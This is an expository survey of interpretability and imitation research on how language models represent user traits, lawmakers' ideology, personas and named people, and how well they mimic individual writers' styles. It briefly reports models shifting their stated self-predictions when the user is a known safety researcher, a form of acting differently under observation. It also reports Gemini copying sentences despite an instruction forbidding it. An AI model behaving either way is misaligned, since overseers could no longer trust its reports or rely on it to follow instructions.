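The edits were not very selective. Steering one attribute in Llama also changed its answers about the other 12 attributes 37 percent of the time on average. Some of these changes may be proper inferences, since a higher income does make a university education more likely, but others probably came from disturbing the model, since a random push changed 13 percent of answers.

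Holmov and colleagues also tested whether artificial cues can substitute for real conversations. They trained probes on prompts with an added statement such as "I don't have much money". Llama's probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on those and 0.72 on the artificial prompts. The comparison is slightly uneven because the labels record what the user stated in the artificial prompts but the model's guess in the natural conversations. Still, the results give reason to doubt that directions found in role-played chats are the ones a model uses with real people.

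Most of each user vector was the same for everybody. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their mean, where 1 means the same direction, so only about a fifth (1 − 0.9²) of a vector's squared length could distinguish one user from another. The mean vector decoded as a male, European, middle-income, apolitical person with benign intentions, but only the intentions were decoded with high confidence.

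This default user is male, while Choi and colleagues found that stories about the user nearly always had a female lead. Both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B but used different conversations, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, they make it doubtful that the model stores one fixed gender for the user and uses it for every question. It may instead form a guess that depends partly on the question.

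### A wrong guess in a large model

These experiments used fairly small models and mostly tested attributes the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6 without choosing attributes in advance. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it.

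An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian words. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

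Such descriptions can contain invented details, so they are more a source of hypotheses than a measurement. In this case, the training data provided independent support. The case is useful because nobody was steering the model, and its reply still changed greatly alongside an apparent, incorrect inference about the user.

### Traits or a person

Every attribute in these experiments is a shared dimension. The four from 2024 have 4, 2, 3 and 3 categories, which makes 72 possible combinations. The nurse would be classed as an older woman with a college education and a middle income, as would millions of others. The 13 attributes of Holmov and colleagues allow about 2.8 million combinations, but if a billion users were spread evenly over them, each combination would still fit about 360 people. Some of the attributes, such as being frustrated or excited, describe a user's mood at one moment in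 a conversation more than they describe the person.

The user-specific part of the vector, as Holmov and colleagues call it, is a position on these same dimensions. Its layout was similar across their three models. After they rotated one model's vectors to line up with another's, the second model's probe read the first model's guess 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent after a random rotation. Common traits would produce that kind of agreement. The results show no representation of the nurse's distrust of new money for administration or of the exception she makes for hospitals, and even a sound user model of this kind would describe people like her rather than her specifically.

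Models treat some individuals differently. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the email address, name and professional background of 280 supposed users. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 5 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Invented people with the same employers as well-known AI researchers produced smaller shifts, so the employer explains only part of the effect. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell.

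This behavioural evidence doesn't show what the models represent about Askell. Representing her as a "prominent safety researcher" might be enough to produce the effect, since such people accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects. In GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect, and Askell ranked 45th. The probes for age and income were not designed to find what a model has stored about a particular person.

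## What a model represents about a named person it imitates

To find out what a model has stored about a particular person, a researcher can give it the person's name and almost nothing else. Any information the model's activations contain about the person must then come from training. This wouldn't work for the nurse, because the model has probably never processed her name, but it does work for politicians, whose differences political scientists have already measured.

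### Probes for 552 lawmakers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the names of 552 politicians. These were the President and everyone who served in the 116th United States Congress (2019 to 2021), including non-voting delegates and members who filled vacated seats. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named person, described only as a politician in the United States. It also began the answer with "In 2019", the name again, and "said that".

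The researchers then tried to use the activations to predict each person's DW-NOMINATE score, a widely used measure of lawmakers' ideology. Political scientists compute these scores by fitting a statistical model to lawmakers' votes on bills, so that people who usually vote together get similar scores. The first dimension runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

The three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Each has 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe to each of the 1,024 heads:

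predicted score of lawmaker i = θ · xᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is the list of that head's activations for lawmaker *i*, and θ is the list of weights. They chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where *yᵢ* is the actual score. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents of its training data. They set λ to 1, trained each probe on a random half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

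They measured success by Spearman rank correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Model | Best single head | Average of the best 32 heads | Same 32 heads on news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

The last column addresses the worry that the models may have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are public, along with the names. The researchers gave each model a similar prompt for 400 American news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining. The predictions agreed well with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically balanced panels of analysts. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so the probes must have found something more general, presumably a left–right direction. The probes were less reliable for 411 political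 parties outside the United States, where the overall correlation in Llama-2 was 0.531. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia and was negative in some other countries.

Kim and colleagues also checked that the probes could not fit just any set of labels. When they shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15. Cubing the original scores, which keeps their order, hardly changed the correlation. Replacing each original score *y* with sin(10*y*), which scrambles the order, lowered it to about 0.55. That is still well above chance, possibly because the transformed scores still differ by party. If a typical Democrat scores −0.4 and a typical Republican 0.5, their transformed scores are 0.76 and −0.96, so a probe that detects only party could still predict much of the variation in the transformed scores.

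### How much of the result is party

Kim and colleagues do not say how well a probe could do from party alone, but this is easy to calculate. Suppose that the parties are the same size and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican. Let *u* be a lawmaker's place in the true ranking, from 0 to 1, and let *g* be 0 for a Democrat and 1 for a Republican. Half the lawmakers are Republicans, and their average place is 3/4, so the average of *u* × *g* is 3/8. This gives

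covariance = 3/8 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/8  
correlation = (1/8) / (1/√12 × 1/2) = √3/2 ≈ 0.866

where 1/√12 and 1/2 are the standard deviations of *u* and *g*. The result hardly depends on equal sizes, since a 55–45 split gives 0.862.

A probe that used only party would do slightly better than the best single head in any of the three models. Averaging 32 heads beats this party-only probe by 0.004 in Llama-2 and 0.019 in Vicuna, and falls just short of it in Mistral. The main correlations are thus compatible with a model that represents almost nothing about a lawmaker except party.

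The comparison is a little unfair to the fitted probes, though. The party-only probe gives all Democrats the same score, so it never puts two of them in the wrong order. A fitted probe has to rank them somehow. If it separated the parties perfectly but ranked the members of each at random, it would score only 0.75. Under the same assumptions,

overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × within-party correlation

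Llama-2's 0.854 would then correspond to a within-party correlation of about 0.42, and Vicuna's 0.885 to about 0.54. If the probes sometimes confused the parties, the within-party figures would have to be even higher. So the activations probably contain some information about who is more moderate or extreme within a party. This is an inference from the totals, because Kim and colleagues report no within-party correlations.

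Two earlier studies report correlations within each party, but for models' answers rather than their activations. Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs and turned the results into a ranking. Its correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, asked a GPT model to place senators on an ideological scale. They found correlations of 0.97 overall, and 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. They note that the overall correlation is high in large part because every method easily separates Democrats from Republicans.

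A chatbot can order senators within a party fairly well when asked, although it may be repeating published rankings. Even a perfect ordering would only place each person on a single shared dimension. With 552 people on one line, many are close together, and two Republicans at the same point may disagree about trade or surveillance. Person-specific structure would have to account for such disagreements.

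### What the political direction does to the output

Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the models as they wrote short statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. At each of the most predictive heads, they changed the activations *x* to

x + α σ θ

where σ is the usual spread of the activations and α sets the strength and direction of the push. GPT-4o rated the statements on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. When α went beyond 30 in either direction, most of the text was incoherent.

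The direction also had some effect on unfamiliar subjects. Given a neutral summary of a nuclear energy law passed after its training, Llama-2 generated arguments for the law whether it was steered in the liberal or conservative direction, but the reasons differed. The liberal version stressed emissions and marginalised communities, while the conservative version stressed independence from Russian and Chinese energy. These responses go beyond repeating a stored opinion, but many politicians could have given either set of reasons.

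Imitating a lawmaker also means predicting what she would do. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) reports steering a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores, then testing it on other political tasks. The steering transferred well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating voting preferences. Zhang concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures. A direction that makes text sound conservative may therefore be poor at predicting how a particular conservative would vote.

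Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied politicians' writing rather than their names. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained probes to predict the author's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning it scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94.5 percent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly 64.4 percent of the time. Tam set no minimum tweet length, so much of the probe's success could come from topics and slogans.

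Tam also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. Five of the ten features that mattered most for party corresponded to recognisable themes. One responded to talk of voting rights, and the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly were all by Democrats.

Amplifying the party direction made the model invent quotations from real people. When pushed to the right, it continued "Medicare for All would" with one attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. The people quoted were mostly from the matching political side, so the direction has some connection to the names of individuals, but linking each person to a party would be enough to produce suitable names. The opinions matched less reliably. For example, when pushed to the left, the model had Barack Obama call adding seats to the Supreme Court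 a "grave threat" to democracy, which is more often a conservative argument. Tam could not trace the quotations to anything these people had said.

### Where models represent personas

These political probes work best on activations from the middle of the network or later. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the most predictive attention heads were mostly in layers 10 to 20. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) used data on 14 "personas" in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* and found the clearest separation between them in the final third of the layers.

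In one study, the personas are single traits or views, such as extraversion, utilitarianism or opposition to immigration. For each persona, the researchers ran 300 statements that fitted it and 300 that did not through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then measured how far apart the two groups of activations were. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups are compact and far apart, rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last.

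Cintas and colleagues also looked for the activations in Llama 3's last layer that best distinguished each persona. The five ethical views shared 17.6 percent of the layer's activations, and at most 1.4 percent were unique to any one view. The four political views shared less, 9.4 percent, and between 2.1 and 5.5 percent were unique to each. It was often difficult to tell one view from others on the same topic, and for most personas, many of the statements the method picked out belonged to a different view.

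The two studies do not necessarily conflict about where in the model the representation is located, because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues predicted a score from a name, while Cintas and colleagues measured the distance between groups of sentences. The layers with the widest separation may have little influence on what the model writes. When Kim and colleagues steered only layers 22 and above in Llama-2, the slant of the text did not change, but it did when they steered the earlier layers. Cintas and colleagues did no steering and describe their results as correlations. Another language model wrote all the statements they used, so some of the separation may reflect that model's writing patterns.

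### The Assistant as a reference point

Researchers often describe other personas by how they differ from the Assistant, a chatbot's default character. The persona vector of a character *p* is

vₚ = h̄ₚ − h̄ₐ

where *h̄ₚ* is the average activation when the instructions tell the model that it is *p*, and *h̄ₐ* is the average for the Assistant. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, takes this definition from work that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. G. also cites Lu and colleagues, who compared many persona directions in 2026 and found that they varied most along what they named the Assistant Axis.

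The definition alone proves little, since one can describe any set of points by their offsets from any one of them. G. tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts anything that distance from another character does not, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. Under each character's instructions, the model summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each. G. then showed these summaries to the model, both as the plain Assistant and in each of the 22 roles, and asked whether it had written them.

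The Assistant was less likely to claim a character's text as its own the further that character was from the Assistant, with a correlation of −0.88. In a first test with ten characters, its average probability of claiming a summary was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. When another character judged the text, its distance from the writer predicted its claims much less well, with an average correlation of −0.26.

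When playing characters far from the Assistant, the model seemed to use the Assistant as a standard of comparison. The best predictor of whether it would claim a text as such a character was how much less uncertain it was about the words in that role than as the Assistant. G. tried replacing the Assistant in this comparison with each of the other characters, and the Assistant was still among the three best choices for seven of the eight most distant characters. It was a poor choice for characters that already resembled it.

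The model also does not distinguish sharply between the characters. When playing the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with probability 0.97, but when playing the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30. It apparently represents the two as similar departures from its usual voice.

### Imitating someone unlike the default

If imitation means moving away from the Assistant, the model might not move far enough. Suppose that a prompt takes the activations only a fraction *c* of the way to where they should be for a given person:

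h = h̄ₐ + c (h̄ₚ − h̄ₐ)

With an illustrative value of *c* = 0.7, the imitation of a person 2 units from the Assistant falls 0.6 units short, and that of a person 10 units away falls 3 units short. Two people who should be 10 units apart end up only 7 apart. Such a shortfall would most affect imitations of the people least like the Assistant, and it would make all the imitations too similar to one another. This would fit the tendency of digital twins to stay close to the base model's answers, but G. did not measure such a shortfall.

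More of a person's writing might help. When G. had the model process another character's text as the Assistant, the words were surprising at first but less surprising as the text went on. So a short profile might be enough for someone who writes like a librarian, but not for the nurse if she is blunt, swears and leaves sentences unfinished.

The evidence comes from stock characters, of whom only Shakespeare was a real person, and a model can produce a recognisable Shakespeare from "thou" and "doth" alone. The distances between characters also tracked how differently they wrote, so they may mostly measure style. They might not show a difference between the Assistant and someone who writes just like it but disagrees with it about nearly everything.

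### Looking for one individual

A model that quotes a senator must at least represent which senator it is quoting. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how compactly models store this information. They took the activations at the last token of a name, such as the final "t" of "Mandelbrot", and fed them back into the same model in place of a word. A short trained vector prompted the model to write out the full name.

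The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of names exactly, compared with 9 percent of arbitrary three-token sequences, so this is not just a general ability to recall recent tokens. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length. When the model could also see the original text, it recovered up to 93 percent of names, presumably by copying them. Morand and colleagues used this method to build the Entity Lens, a tool that shows the name that can be decoded at each point in a text. For the words "City of Lights", it produced "Paris".

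These representations contain more than spelling. A linear map trained on only 50 examples could turn the representation of a landmark into that of its country well enough that the model wrote the right country for 74 percent of new landmarks.

A name identifies one individual, whereas a position on a left-right scale does not. But a language model can keep track of who someone is without modeling how that person thinks.

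Sparse autoencoders could help look for finer detail, since they break activations into many narrow features. The writer Gwern connected them with author inference in the title of a 2025 piece, "Quantifying Truesight With SAEs", listed in the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on Gwern's website. A useful test would count the features that respond to one person's text but not to text by others of the same age, party and profession.

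A study from March 2026 seems at first to have found individuals in the activations. Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, used recordings of 30 people reading sentences while researchers tracked their eye movements and measured their brain activity by EEG, with electrodes on the scalp. They ran the same sentences through Qwen 2.5 7B and trained a separate linear probe for each reader to predict that reader's response to each word:

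response of reader i to word w = x(w) · βᵢ + bᵢ

Here *x(w)* is a summary of the model's activations for the word, *βᵢ* is the reader's list of weights and *bᵢ* is a constant. Separate probes for each reader reached an average correlation of 0.183 for one band of fast brain activity, compared with 0.020 for a single probe trained on everybody. For pupil size, a probe reached 0.369 on the reader it was trained on and 0.143 on other readers. Probes trained on the first and second halves of a session pointed in similar directions. Separate probes had no real advantage in predicting how often a reader looked at a word, which depends mostly on the word. The results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

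The model processes only the sentence, so *x(w)* is the same for all 30 readers. Everything specific to a reader is in *βᵢ* and *bᵢ*, which Subramanian and colleagues fitted to that reader's recordings. They conclude that language models contain person-specific neural directions, but the equation suggests that the person-specific information comes from the fitting. Someone could similarly predict each customer's taste in wine from a table of acidity and sweetness by fitting separate weights for each customer. The fit would show that the table describes wine usefully, but the table would contain nothing about the customers.

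The control experiments support this reading. The probes did nearly as well, at 0.179, when the researchers replaced the 50 main directions of the activations with 50 random ones. Older word vectors, which involve no language model, also gave individual probes an advantage, though a smaller one. The study is good evidence that readers differ in stable ways in how they respond to words, and that a language model's activations are a rich description of words. It provides little evidence about whether a model represents a person, and the researchers did not test whether adding a reader's direction changes what the model writes.

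### Two lawmakers with the same score

None of these experiments compares people who match on every measured dimension. Most of what such a test needs already exists. A researcher could pair lawmakers from the same party who have nearly the same DW-NOMINATE ideology score, then look for bills on which they voted differently after the model's training ended. If the model's activations for the two names predicted those votes, party, ideology or memorised voting records could not easily explain the result. Swapping one lawmaker's activations for the other's should then swap the predicted votes, as in Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments with artificial agents.

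A simpler first step would be to report the within-party correlations for the probes of Kim and colleagues, whose data and code are public.

These experiments also left out the largest models. The political probes and the Entity Lens used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and G.'s had 70 billion. Much larger models recognise thousands of writers, each from a single text, so they may store far more about individuals than these experiments could detect.

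## Imitating how a person writes

Even a model that can recognise a writer from a paragraph usually doesn't write like her when given only a few samples and told to imitate them. This finding depends on how researchers measure similarity in style, and some of the apparent successes come from copying or shared subject matter.

### Turning style into a distance

Most of the recent tests use a style-embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers usually train it on texts by a great many people, so that texts by the same author get similar vectors and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. Researchers then compare the vector *u* of an imitation with the vector *v* of a real text, often by cosine distance:

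distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. To interpret other values, researchers measure the distance between many pairs of human texts and choose the threshold that best separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs. An imitation succeeds if its distance to the person's real writing falls below that threshold.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set their threshold using reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. They tested six style-embedding models, and a version of LUAR that its developers had trained on Reddit posts was best at telling pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. With this model, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The distance threshold that best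 separated the two kinds of pairs was 0.265.

The distances for same-author and different-author pairs overlap. If both sets of distances follow bell curves of the same width, the published figures imply that about 17 percent of same-author pairs lie above the threshold and about 7 percent of different-author pairs lie below it. Someone who wasn't trying to imitate an author would therefore pass as that author about one time in 14.

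These vectors also capture some of the subject matter. In Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti's *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, a version of LUAR was the best at finding other texts by the same author. But *Authorship identification under domain shift* reports that it scored only 0.106 for independence from content, compared with 0.323 for a model trained to rely less on topic. *StyleDistance* (2024) gives this as a reason not to use LUAR to measure style transfer. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) found that such vectors owe much of their success to style, though separating style completely from content may be impossible. The Amazon data reduce the problem because no reviewer wrote twice about the same product category, so the same-author average of 0.197 already reflects a change of subject.

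### One hundred Amazon reviewers

For the imitation test, Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style and split six of each person's reviews into two sets of three. They gave six language models one set at a time, about 2,100 words per set, and had each model write a new review in a product category that the set did not cover. They used two prompts. The simple one was an instruction to learn the person's style. The complex one also listed features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and included a rule against copying sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

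In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the simple prompt and the second for the complex one.

| Model | Mean distance | Below the threshold | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
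| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |

Every model except Gemini passed less often than the roughly 7 percent we would expect from strangers. Claude's imitations were about as far from the target as another customer's reviews, and the other four models' imitations were further away.

Gemini's lead came with extensive copying. Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's two sets of reviews and found 58 exactly repeated sentences across all reviewers. Gemini copied about 700 under each prompt, including the one that forbade copying. It once reused a reviewer's long complaint almost word for word, changing only the reference to the brand. Claude copied less than the reviewers repeated themselves, so its few successes look more like real imitation.

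Most of the other models repeated phrases too rarely. People reuse favourite phrases from one review to the next, so a rule against copying phrases makes an imitation less faithful.

The consistency of a reviewer's own samples best predicted how well a model imitated that reviewer. The correlation between the spread of the samples and the distance of the imitation ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek (not statistically significant) to 0.66 for Gemini. Reviewers with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate.

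Part of the consistency result may be arithmetic. Let *g* be the imitation's vector, *xᵢ* the samples' vectors and *c* the average of the samples. If every text's vector has length 1, then

average distance from g to the samples = ½‖g − c‖² + ½ × average of ‖xᵢ − c‖²

The second term is the spread of the samples. The model can't change this spread, so an equally good imitation of a less consistent reviewer scores worse. The term differs by only about 0.02 between the most and least consistent of the 100 reviewers. How much of the correlation it explains depends on how much the scores vary between reviewers.

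Gupta and Ishihara generated the reviews in December 2025 and January 2026, so the results say nothing about the stronger models released since.

### The model's own accent

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) also found that an imitation can be further from its target's writing than a stranger's writing is. The study used 50 bloggers and Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight Chinese model. Cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, averaged 0.756 for texts by the same blogger and 0.626 for texts by different bloggers. Without any information about a blogger's style, Qwen scored 0.484, and the best of three imitation methods raised this only to 0.508.

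The imitations differed enough for LUAR to identify which ones had the same target, with an AUC of 0.918, although shared subject matter may explain some of this. But imitations of two different bloggers were on average only 0.142 apart (a similarity of 0.858), while two real bloggers were 0.374 apart. The simulated people thus differ from one another less than the real people do (under-dispersion), as they would if each prompt moved the model only part of the way from its default voice to the blogger's.

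Another language model, acting as judge, ranked the methods differently. It strongly preferred the one in which Qwen first wrote a profile of the blogger's style and then used that profile to write the imitation. These imitations matched 54 percent of the traits on the judge's list, compared with 43 percent for the bloggers' own posts, so the judge was favoring caricatures of the bloggers' styles.

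Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o samples of people's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite a text in each person's style. The four prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six methods of authorship verification, which estimate whether two texts share an author, mostly rejected the imitations, and no prompt consistently did better than the others.

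On the emails, LUAR correctly rejected imitations at a 69 percent higher rate than real messages by other people. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the targets' writing. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may partly be detecting machine-written text. Sawant argues against this, because a pure machine detector could not tell imitations of different people apart. But the vectors could easily reflect both the target and the machine, and if they do, one can't tell from a poor score how much the model has captured about the person.

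Human impostors can also copy a habit without the rule behind it. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could tell that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

### When the subject gives the author away

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, obtained much higher scores in some genres. They gave six language models five samples by each of 400 everyday authors, along with a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for a new text with that content. They also ran four of the models without any samples. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the five-sample figure first and the no-sample figure second:

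| Genre | Verified as the same author | Author among the top five guesses | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 97% / 94% | 92% / 88% | 20% / 0.4% |
| Email | 96% / 86% | 60% / 29% | 54% / 2% |
| Forums | 66% / 53% | 36% / 19% | 21% / 1% |
| Blogs | 21% / 10% | 44% / 20% | 19% / 1% |

The acceptance rates without writing samples are a baseline. In news, the verifier accepted 94 percent of texts by a model that had been given none of the journalist's writing. Wang and colleagues compared each imitation with the original text that the summary was based on, so the two shared content, and journalists also tend to cover the same subjects repeatedly. Providing samples raised acceptance by only about 3 percentage points in news and 10 to 13 points in the other genres.

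This helps to explain why two studies that used emails from the energy company Enron seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues' verifiers accepted about 96 percent of the imitations, while Zeng and Nini's methods rejected most of theirs. Zeng and Nini point out that Wang and colleagues relied on a custom-built verifier. But Zeng and Nini also had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text for every target, and they masked content words for three of their six methods. Subject matter could therefore do little to help an imitation pass, so their result is the better guide to style.

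Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten barely changed accuracy. When Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the new text, the share of imitated emails for which the top five guesses included the right author fell from 69 to 36 percent, averaged over three models. They suggest that such samples vary too little for the model to pick up the author's habits.

### Training on one author

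Fine-tuning can produce much better imitations. The simplest demonstration of what such training can pick up starts from nothing. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained separate small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, on the books of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each training set had 643,041 tokens and left out one book. They then measured how well each model predicted the books left out:

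loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens)

A lower loss means better prediction. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on an author's other books had the lowest loss on that author's remaining book, so choosing the model with the lowest loss identified the author every time. The method also attributed the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson rather than L. Frank Baum, as scholars now do.

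Stropkay and colleagues trained new models on altered texts to find out which features mattered. Models trained on only the content words reliably learned author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors. Models trained on only function words, such as "the" and "of", did so for five, and models trained on only the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech did so for three. The author-specific patterns are therefore largely in the choice of words. These tiny models were each trained only on one author's books and presumably did not represent how the author thought, but surface statistics were enough for a model of Austen to predict her prose better than a model of Dickens could.

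Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether readers notice the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of the passage's content. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

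Readers then compared a human imitation with a model's without knowing which was which. The 28 expert readers came from the same writing programmes, and the 516 general readers all had college degrees. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the model's passage (1 means no preference) and the corresponding share of choices.

| Readers and question | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
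| Experts: closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Experts: better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned passages had little word-for-word overlap with the originals, so direct copying probably doesn't explain their low detection rate.

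The models were compared with human writers imitating the same authors, not with the authors themselves. The comparison was uneven because the human writers worked from 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned models had trained on every book by the author. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average. But authors with larger bodies of work did not get better imitations, so the amount of text does not fully explain the results.

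### What fine-tuning changes

Samples in a prompt are evidence about the author, but nothing tells the model where its own habits differ from hers. Fine-tuning corrects those differences directly. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, write the correction at each position in the training text as

r = e − p

Here *p* is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, and *e* is a list with 1 for the token the author used and 0 for the others. Suppose the nurse ends a letter with "Onwards", and the model had given "Onwards" a probability of 0.01 and "Best" 0.60. The correction is +0.99 for "Onwards" and −0.60 for "Best". Each letter therefore shifts the model from its usual wording toward hers.

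Zhang and colleagues calculated how such corrections would affect a new prompt and applied them to the model's output without changing its weights. When Qwen3-8B wrote titles for researchers' papers, their word overlap with the real titles was 0.440 with this method, 0.461 with fine-tuning and 0.372 with five samples in the prompt. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning on this task apparently comes from shifting word probabilities, which doesn't require a richer model of the author.

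The readers' study also suggests that losing the model's own writing habits matters. Cliché density explained about 16 percent of the link between a passage's detection score and the experts' preferences before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards.

Fine-tuning may still have taught GPT-4o something deeper about each author, but the task could reveal little of it. The instructions already described what happens in the passage, so the model only had to supply the wording, not decide what the author would notice or leave out. A useful control would be to show readers a passage from a model fine-tuned on a different novelist. If it did nearly as well, most of the improvement would come from sounding less like a chatbot. Memorisation also makes the results harder to interpret. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that fine-tuning on one author's books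 can lead a model to reproduce text it had already memorised, including text by other authors.

### Style without identity

A 2026 experiment separated a text's style from its source by having language models imitate one another. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 requests in the style of one of the others. The prompt either named the model to imitate or gave three anonymous sample answers. The researchers then fine-tuned three other models on these answers, 36 times in all, and asked the fine-tuned models who they were.

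A classifier that could tell the three original models apart 82 percent of the time measured the change in style. On average, its score for the imitated model rose by 13.7 percentage points in the imitations and by 10.6 points in what the newly trained models wrote on unrelated subjects. The new models claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often, which is indistinguishable from zero. Compared with models trained on human answers, they were 17.7 points more likely to claim to be from the family of the model that had written the answers they were trained on. In repeated runs of the strongest imitation, in which Gemini imitated GPT-4o, the classifier's score for GPT-4o rose by 30.5 points in the new models' writing, but they did not claim to be GPT more often.

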